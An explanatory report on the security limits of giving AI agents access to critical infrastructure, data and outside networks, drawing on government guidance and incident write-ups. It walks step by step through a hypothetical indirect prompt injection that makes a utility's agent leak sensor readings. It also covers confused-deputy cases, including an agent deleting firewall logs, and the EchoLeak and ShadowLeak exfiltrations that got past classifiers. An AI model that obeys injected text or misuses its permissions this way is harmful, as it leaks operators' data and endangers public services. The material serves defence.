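# Security and governance limits on connecting AI agents to critical infrastructure and outside networks

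## What is an AI agent, and what is a critical system?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a search, a database query, an email account or a command to a machine. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, health care, finance and transport. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* reports that agents increasingly operate inside critical infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

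An AI agent is useful because it can read data, operate tools and reach other systems. Each of these abilities also gives the operator of a grid, a hospital or a bank a reason to refuse the agent access or limit it. How much access to allow depends on how the agent works and on how the systems that run a public service differ from an office network.

### The parts of an agent

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as having at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools, letting it take a range of discretionary actions. Nine months later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity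 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used nearly the same wording to define "SI agents". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.

The split between model and scaffolding matters for security. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email on its own. It can write a request to do so, and the scaffolding, which is ordinary software, carries it out or rejects it.

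ASD's ACSC and its partners describe the model as surrounded by external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The external data are documents, databases and web pages that the scaffolding fetches and gives to the model. Memory stores what the agent may need later. Planning turns a loose goal (the agencies' example is "minimise downtime for this server") into a series of steps. Some systems also create sub-agents, which each take on part of the job. Designers also set triggers, which are conditions on which the agent acts, so an agent may start work when a reading changes or an email arrives, without a person prompting it.

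A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model, but a chatbot's answer goes to a person, who decides what to do about it, while an agent's output can go straight into a tool. NIST limited its call for evidence to agents that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system itself. It excluded chatbots and look-up systems that do not act on their own. This boundary is sensible, but a chatbot crosses it if it is given even one tool that writes to a database.

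ASD's ACSC points out that each added component widens the attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in. A web search can bring a stranger's text into the model's input. If the agent has access to computing infrastructure, an attacker who has gained influence over the agent can use it to run scripts or send emails.

### One turn of the loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and agents in general follow the same basic pattern.

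The scaffolding first assembles a prompt, the complete text it will send to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools (each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts), facts about the working environment, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the scaffolding runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

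A turn begins with the user's request and ends with the agent's closing message, and it can include hundreds of tool calls. The closing message may be the least important product of the turn. Bolin notes that the main output in Codex is often the code the agent writes or edits along the way. With other tools, the main output could be a payment or a changed setting.

Each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, counting input and output together. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the scaffolding replaces the history with a shorter version. In a long job, the model may therefore be working from a condensed account of its own earlier steps.

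Tool results also go into the same prompt as the instructions. OpenAI's interface labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these labels do not isolate the operator's instructions from text on a web page the agent has opened. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

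### Critical infrastructure, IT and OT

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. Read broadly, this definition covers whole industries. CISA has recently moved to a narrower one. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes an agency official, Andersen, on looking for the specific systems whose compromise would do the most real-world damage, such as grid connections, communications networks or health care databases. The narrower reading is more useful for decisions about agents because systems in the same industry can carry very different risks. A mistake in a power company's substation controls can cause a blackout,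 which is far more serious than a mistake in answering billing enquiries.

Engineers have their own version of this distinction. Information technology (IT) handles business data. Operational technology (OT) is the computers that monitor or control physical equipment: the controller that opens a valve, the system that balances load on a line. The two used to have little in common, since OT ran on specialised hardware, with its own protocols, in isolation. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how cheap standard networking has replaced much of that older equipment, so that OT now looks more like IT and has considerably less isolation from the outside world. (The institute opened a revision of the guide in January 2026 with NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).)

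IT and OT still rank their priorities differently. In IT, the main concern is usually keeping data secret and correct. A short outage is tolerable, and rebooting a machine is a normal repair. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the physical process next, and even a momentary stop may be unacceptable. Many of these processes run continuously, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead and test exhaustively before they install anything. A command that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Even access controls must not hamper a person who is responding to an emergency.

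The same priorities make OT hard to defend. Both the vendor and the user need to test each software update thoroughly before installation, and many plants run operating systems that no longer receive security fixes. Some devices have no encryption, error logging or password protection, and lack the computing power to add them. An operator that installs a third-party security product without the vendor's approval may lose its support contract. OT equipment also stays in use longer. NIST puts the life of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, sometimes more, so a controller installed today could still be running in 2040, long after today's AI models have been withdrawn.

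An agent's mistakes in OT are harder to remedy than ordinary software mistakes, because taking a program offline and restoring a backup does not repair a burnt-out generator. OT therefore has its own discipline, functional safety, which aims to keep control systems from causing physical harm when something fails. It uses safety instrumented systems, which are sets of sensors, logic and actuators that bring a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. These are often independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some newer designs let the two communicate.

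### The Purdue model, level by level

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts the site's devices and networks into layers, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Nine agencies from seven countries, among them CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model to sort AI applications in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025.

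| Level | What is there | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and other devices that touch the physical process | Mainly a source of data, for training predictive models or spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate a process or line automatically | Small pre-trained models inside some modern controllers, for detecting local anomalies, balancing load or maintaining a known safe state |
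| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and the screens on which operators watch one process | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, and historians, the databases that store past readings | Predicting maintenance needs from historian data; recommendations to support operators' decisions |
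| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | IT for business and corporate processes | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, to measure operations, detect threats and choose defences |

The agencies call the uses in the table "established and potential", so some may not be in use today. But small models already run at level 1, about as close to the machinery as software gets, so a ban on all AI in operational technology (OT) would be an odd rule to propose. The clearer division is by type of AI. Predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The agencies also place agents at levels 4 and 5.

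CISA and ASD's ACSC describe several properties that help explain this split. A predictive model for a pump takes a known set of readings and returns a number or a category, which engineers can check against years of records. A language model accepts any text. Its developers usually build some randomness into its output, so the same input can produce different answers. It can also give plausible but false answers. AI systems may also be too slow for the strict timing of a control process. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

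One of the agencies' examples for levels 4 and 5, "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems", does not fit the pattern well. Software that only reads exported data can raise an alarm about a controller, but to defend the controller by itself it would have to change something at a lower level. The level at which an agent runs is therefore only a rough guide to what it can affect, and its access is a better one.

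### Three kinds of access

Sensitive data are data that would help an attacker or harm someone if they leaked. For an industrial operator, CISA and ASD's ACSC single out engineering records such as network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams and safety documentation, which remain useful to attackers for years. They also include process readings such as voltage, pressure and flow, which can persist in a model trained on them even though they seem short-lived. The operator wants the agent to see such data because it can otherwise give only generic advice, but the security team worries because an agent can disclose anything it can read.

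Some tools let an agent make lasting changes outside itself, such as editing a record, sending a payment, altering a setting or moving a machine. Operators want these tools because staff do not have to carry out each recommendation by hand. Security teams worry about them because a wrong output from the model directly causes an action, and because anyone who steers the agent gains its permissions.

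Connections to outside networks let the agent exchange data with systems the operator does not control, such as websites, suppliers' services and email. The operator wants these connections because much of the information an agent needs, such as product recalls and weather forecasts, comes from outside. But they can also let the operator's data out and untrusted content in. Untrusted content is anything that someone outside the organisation could have written.

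One tool often grants more than one kind of access. Through an email account, an agent can read years of confidential messages, send new ones in the owner's name, and receive mail from anyone. Web search also sends information out, in the search terms, even though it looks read-only.

### A utility's maintenance agent

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that power companies already use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to repair first, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert quoted in the article says most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators opened an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).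 Forecasting demand and prioritising repairs do not require an agent, since a predictive model can, for example, rank equipment by risk of failure and leave the rest to people.

CISA and ASD's ACSC work through a fictional case of this simpler kind. An operator wants warning of generator failures 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Because the case is fictional, these targets are not evidence of what such systems achieve. Under the assessment, false alarms should be rare so they don't wear out the operators. The risk it lists, that the utility might replace equipment too early, is modest.

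Now suppose an electric utility builds an agent. The agent runs on the business network, at level 4, and has a language model and tools for three tasks. It can query a database of sensor history, which the utility exports from the historian at level 3. It can search the web and open pages to read bulletins from equipment suppliers about defects and recommended repairs. It can also file work orders in the system where maintenance crews get their jobs.

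On a typical morning, the agent might find that a transformer is running warmer than it did last year under the same load. The reading goes into the prompt, and the model requests a search for bulletins on that type of transformer. The scaffolding fetches a supplier's page, which advises owners to inspect a cooling fan, and adds the page's text to the prompt. The model then requests a work order for the inspection, the scaffolding files it, and the turn ends with a short message to the maintenance planner.

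The agent thus has all three kinds of access, since it can read sensitive data in the sensor history, make changes in the work-order system, and connect to outside networks through web search. It has no tool that sends commands to equipment, so it cannot open a breaker or adjust a voltage. A work order still has physical consequences because it sends a crew to a live site and may lead them to take a transformer out of service.

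## How can outsiders steer an agent through what it reads?

When the utility's maintenance agent opens a supplier's bulletin, the scaffolding adds the page's text to the same prompt that holds the utility's instructions, so whoever wrote the page has written part of the model's input. If an attacker uses that text to steer the model, the attack is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it without interacting with the agent directly. An attacker could also put the text in an email or a shared file.

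### Why a prompt has no firm boundary

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. The model receives the utility's instructions and the supplier's page as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to give more weight to instructions like the utility's, and they can mark the page's text as data. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the page, but nothing in the software guarantees that it won't.

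Such a guarantee would also be hard to define. The utility wants the bulletin to influence the agent. If the supplier advises owners to inspect a cooling fan, the agent should file a work order. A rule that outside text must never affect the agent's actions would make the agent useless. The agent has to act on some of what it reads and ignore the rest, and the model makes that judgment anew each time.

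Engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the placeholder, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

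On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, an NCSC technical director, warns against comparing the two attacks. He grants that they look alike. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. But a database engine distinguishes commands from data, and parameterised queries work because they keep the two apart. A model has only tokens, so a similar fix would have nothing to separate. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection completely, the way they can fix SQL injection.

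David C worries that engineers who think of prompt injection as the new SQL injection will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, or buy a product that claims to be one. A filter that blocks known attack phrases is a poor substitute, since an attacker can reword the attack in endless ways. He also recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Security habits improved only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same pattern now that companies are building language models into most of their applications.

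This argument is based on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future model that can keep instructions separate from data. But an operator choosing an agent in 2026 can use only current models.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For example, an outsider cannot plant instructions in what an agent reads if it reads only its owner's text. If the agent cannot send information out, an attacker may still distort its answers but will never receive the data.

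The dangerous combination can come about gradually. A utility might connect the agent to its sensor history in spring, because the agent's advice was too general, and add web search in autumn so that the agent can find bulletins. Each request looks reasonable to the person who approves it, and only someone who looks at both together would see the problem.

Sabotage requires fewer agent capabilities than data theft, because the attacker doesn't need to get anything back. The agent only has to read untrusted content and have one tool that can change something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 counts any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on its user's behalf. Anthropic adds that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises them.

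### An attack on the maintenance agent

The utility's agent has all three, since its web requests can carry information out. An attack on it might go like this.

1. The attacker publishes a page that looks like a defect bulletin for a common type of transformer and adds text aimed at AI agents. The attacker doesn't need to know which utilities will read it, let alone break into their networks. (Breaking into a real supplier's site would also work.)
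2. Weeks later, a transformer at the utility runs warm. The agent searches for bulletins, the search returns the attacker's page among others, and the scaffolding adds its text to the prompt.
3. The model treats the added text as part of its job and requests a query of the sensor history that goes far beyond the one transformer. The scaffolding runs the query, because the agent has permission to read the whole database.
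4. The model then requests another page from the attacker's site, and the request carries some of the readings with it. To the scaffolding this is one more web look-up. The attacker's server keeps a record of every request it receives, including this one.
5. The agent goes back to its original task, files a sensible work order for a cooling fan and sends the maintenance planner its usual short message.

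The agent never exceeds its permissions in this sequence. Its log shows a database query and some web look-ups, as on any other morning, and the planner has no reason to open it. Meanwhile, the attacker has load and temperature readings that could help someone work out when part of the grid is under strain.

With different text, the attacker could have the agent use the work-order system to request urgent work on a healthy transformer. A crew might take it out of service before anyone questioned the order. The attacker still could not open a breaker. The attack may also fail because the search engine never lists the page or because the model ignores the injected text, as the better models now usually do.

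### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks access tricks the program into using its own access for them. The maintenance agent is a confused deputy in this attack because it can query the sensor history and the attacker cannot.

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a fictional procurement agent. A company wants the agent to approve purchases and deal with vendors, so the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and checks these permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

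The same guidance describes a simpler case in which the attacker is an insider. A company's update agent has broad write access so that it can install patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion no matter who asks.

In ordinary software, the usual fix is to check the rights of whoever made the request instead of the deputy's. That would work for the update agent, whose request came from an identifiable employee. It is much harder for the maintenance agent, whose prompt mixes text from the utility, a database and several websites. When the model requests a query, the scaffolding receives only the request and cannot reliably trace it back to the sentence that caused it.

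This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent has, and to focus on ordinary software that limits what a misled agent can do. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too great, the job may not suit a language model.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, answers employees' questions by retrieving their emails and documents. In 2025, an outsider could extract this material through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw and called it EchoLeak.

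*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker's email could make Copilot leak a company's confidential information without the employee clicking on anything. The email sat in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it along with the company's own material. Text injected in the email then led Copilot to include confidential details in its answer, in a form that made the employee's program send them to the attacker's server while displaying the answer. Microsoft had three safeguards: a classifier to catch prompt injections, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of approved domains from which the program could load content. The attack got past all three.

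The flaw exposed that employee's emails and every file the employee could open, because Copilot could read them all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes EchoLeak as a combination of an outsider's email, access to the organisation's content and an outbound path. The data left through the way a program displays Copilot's answer. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a security team that checked its tools for a way out might have found none.

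Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing it on its own servers in the spring and finished in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft said it knew of no cases where the flaw had been exploited against customers.

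Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Researchers ran the attack, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone else had. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier flaw in the same assistant, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An attack using it also began with an email and gathered sensitive information from the user's inbox, but unlike EchoLeak, it required the user to click a link to send the information out.

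The lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because an employee would have seen a broken image at most. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, would have been even harder to notice. That attack also started with a crafted email, in a Gmail account the user had connected to ChatGPT, but the data left from ChatGPT's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers could have missed the leak completely. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and a fix followed in early August, again with no evidence of victims, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

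### Defences against an attacker who adapts

EchoLeak got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to stop such attacks. Other defences have also failed against attackers who study them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

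The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had often tested them against a fixed set of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt. In their main tests, a program proposed an attack, received a score for how well it worked, and revised it over many rounds. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

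Two of the defences work through the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still acts on it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

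Separate classifiers that screen text for injections also did badly. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate text. The researchers still think classifiers are worth using, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

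On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group broke every one.

These conditions favored the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and in the tests of classifiers the attacking program could see how suspicious the classifier rated each attempt. Someone attacking the maintenance agent from outside would get far less feedback, perhaps only whether data arrived. The figures therefore don't predict how often attacks succeed in daily use, but they are a strong reason to distrust any low success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks.

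### What training has achieved

Developers now train their leading models to resist injected text, and the models have become much better at it. The best recent figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped build it. Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the contestants' attacks that had worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios, in which a successful attack does irreversible harm such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment.

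Anthropic published these results in September 2026. They give the probability that an attacker finds at least one working attack within a set number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the most robust was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%, so an operator's choice of model can change the risk more than twentyfold on this test. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest of its line: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.)

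The fall from 6.5% to 1.0% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 illustrates the labs' case. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's product safeguards against prompt injection, which suggests that the improvement comes from the model itself. Those safeguards check tool results before the model acts on them and, in some products, block calls that look dangerous, so a finished product may resist attacks better than the table indicates.

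The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of task. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, in 0.3% when it wrote code, and in 0.0% when it used tools, which is closest to what the maintenance agent does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom worked, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An operator who looked only at the figure for direct attacks would underestimate the risk to an agent.

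The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 comes from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. In 23% of those runs, another of Anthropic's classifiers had switched the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which resisted the attacks about as well. These details make the exact figure uncertain but don't change the overall result much.

A more serious doubt is that the benchmark replays attacks that people wrote against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to make it score worse. This makes the comparison fair, but the table therefore measures resistance only to attackers who have never studied Fable 5.1, and a real attacker could study it because it is on public sale. Fable 5.1 may well hold up better than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, since it faced a large collection of attacks that had already worked on other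 strong models, but replayed attacks cannot show how much better.

### Why a low rate can still be too high

An attacker can usually try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a 0.1% success rate, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same probability. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, so a low success rate gives little protection to an agent that reads email from anyone. An agent that only opens web pages it has searched for is harder to reach that many times.

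The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often untrue in practice. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed against one agent in a hundred and never against the other 99. In that case, 100 attempts on an agent picked at random still have only a 1% chance of success, and the formula greatly overstates the danger to any one operator. The formula understates the danger when the attacker learns from each failure, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and a defender who notices the early ones can respond before one works.

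Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, differed widely from the formula's predictions. VentureBeat took the figures from the system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had about a 79% chance of succeeding within eight attempts and would almost certainly have succeeded within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Repetition therefore helped much less than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks or attacks never worked however often the attacker tried, but it still more than quadrupled the success rate. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

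The utility would need to know how often a determined attacker could mislead its own agent, with its particular tools, over the years it stays in service. A benchmark that stops at 15 attempts with ready-made attacks does not measure this. The rate the utility can accept also depends on how much harm a single success does. If one attack in a thousand led to an unnecessary fan inspection, the utility would lose a few hours of a crew's time. If that attack instead copied the sensor history to a stranger's server, the utility could not undo the leak.

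## What is exposed when the model or its tools belong to another company?

Unless the utility runs the model itself, the scaffolding sends the model's host every reading the agent looks up in the utility's sensor history, even if nobody attacks the agent. Some of the data then goes on to the companies that make the agent's tools.

### Where a temperature reading goes

When the maintenance agent looks up a transformer that is running warm, the database query runs on the utility's own network, but the readings then go to the model's provider in the prompt. The scaffolding resends the prompt after each tool call, so the provider may receive the readings many times in one turn. Encryption protects them in transit, but the provider's servers normally have to decrypt them before the model can process them. The utility then relies on the provider's rules about who may see them.

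By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also sets a 30-day limit for customers who call its models from their own software, with exceptions for legal requirements and misuse. Customers of both companies can apply for "zero data retention", under which the provider generally does not store the text. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store the text to comply with the law or combat misuse.

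Zero retention may not cover an agent. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it applies to plain calls to a model but not to Claude Managed Agents, a service that stores an agent's sessions. Customers can delete the session transcripts, which are not deleted automatically. Who processes the data also depends on where the utility buys the model. If the utility uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data under its own retention rules. If it uses Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data, although the utility might assume that Microsoft does.

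The agent's tools create more copies of its text, which the model provider's promise to delete text after 30 days does not cover. A search company receives the agent's search terms, and a query that names a type of transformer and its fault suggests that the utility owns one in poor condition. If another company hosts the work-order system, it holds the orders for as long as the utility keeps its maintenance records, perhaps for decades.

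CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a foreign supplier may also have to follow its own government's directions, even when they conflict with the operator's interests. A Canadian utility should therefore ask where a provider is based as well as where its servers are, because an American company is still subject to American law when it stores the data in Canada.

### Why diagrams and readings are sensitive

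A network diagram shows an intruder which machines lead to a controller. An asset list gives makes and software versions, which the intruder can compare with published flaws that plants are slow to fix. A logic diagram shows which conditions shut a process down, and therefore which safeguards an intruder would have to defeat to keep it running dangerously. The operator can change a stolen password in a minute, but would have to rebuild part of the plant to make a stolen diagram useless.

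A year of voltage readings reveals much more than a single reading because it shows how the equipment responds to strain. In a factory, readings can also reveal how the company makes its product. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that gathering operational data in one place lets an attacker plan a more precise attack on the equipment. The database that the utility built for its agent gathers data in this way.

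Readings that a provider would otherwise keep only briefly can last longer if it trains a model on them. A model does not normally change when it processes a prompt, so the provider can get rid of a reading by deleting its logs. Training a model on those logs, however, adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar text more likely. The weights then hold statistical traces of the readings, which the agencies warn may stay accessible for longer. Models sometimes repeat rare passages from their training data word for word. Nobody can find and delete one customer's readings in the weights, so the reliable remedy is to train a new model without them.

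### Access tokens and connectors

An agent needs credentials to use other systems. It often gets them through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another without being given a password. When an employee connects an AI tool to a mailbox and clicks "Allow", the mail service issues an access token, a string of characters that the tool sends with each request. The token grants a set of permissions. A refresh token often lets the tool get new access tokens without asking the employee again.

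The mail service usually accepts a token from anyone who presents it. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that a stolen token can therefore give someone lasting access without a password or a second login check.

A connector is software that links an agent to an outside service. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions and runs the ones the model requests. A developer can write one server that works with every agent that supports the standard.

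The utility can run its own MCP servers and keep the tokens on its own network. If it uses a supplier-hosted connector instead, the supplier holds the tokens. A supplier may hold tokens for all its customers, so a single break-in could give an attacker access to all their systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agent systems gather prompts, company documents and secret keys in one place, which makes them attractive targets.

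### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens in this way against customers of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many of those customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own customers.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June, according to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens, according to the same statement, which CyberScoop also covered. Salesloft did not explain how they got into the GitHub account.

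Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), writing for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the attackers then exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, and Google judged that finding these was their main aim. If a company had pasted a password into a support ticket, the attackers could therefore get into a system that the company had never connected to Drift.

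Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that the thefts affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. By 28 August, Google had found that the attackers had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and it told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

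The attackers used stolen tokens and did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they tricked a language model, and they could have stolen tokens from a supplier of ordinary software just as easily. The case still matters for agents because every service an agent uses needs a connector, and each hosted connector gives attackers another place to steal tokens.

### Vercel and Context.ai

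In 2026, attackers reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, through an AI company. Vercel was not a customer of that company, whereas Drift's customers had chosen to use Drift.

That company, Context.ai, offered a consumer product called AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Trend Micro says the attack began around February 2026, when malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, told the one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

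According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then Vercel's internal systems. There, the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings an application reads when it runs. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker got variables that customers had not marked. Some of these could still contain passwords or keys, so Vercel told customers to replace them. Vercel said the theft affected a limited subset of customers, and it closed the incident on 16 October.

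Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Vercel says the attack on Context.ai may have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. Both points are fair, but an operator can change only the settings. At the utility, a planner who connected a work account to a free AI assistant could create the same opening through a supplier the purchasing department had never heard of.

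### Malicious tools under familiar names

An attacker doesn't need to break into a supplier if an operator installs the attacker's own tool. ASD's ACSC and its partners use "squatting" to mean publishing a malicious tool or agent under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. A developer in a hurry might install the wrong one, and an agent that can look for new tools by itself might pick the malicious tool with no person involved.

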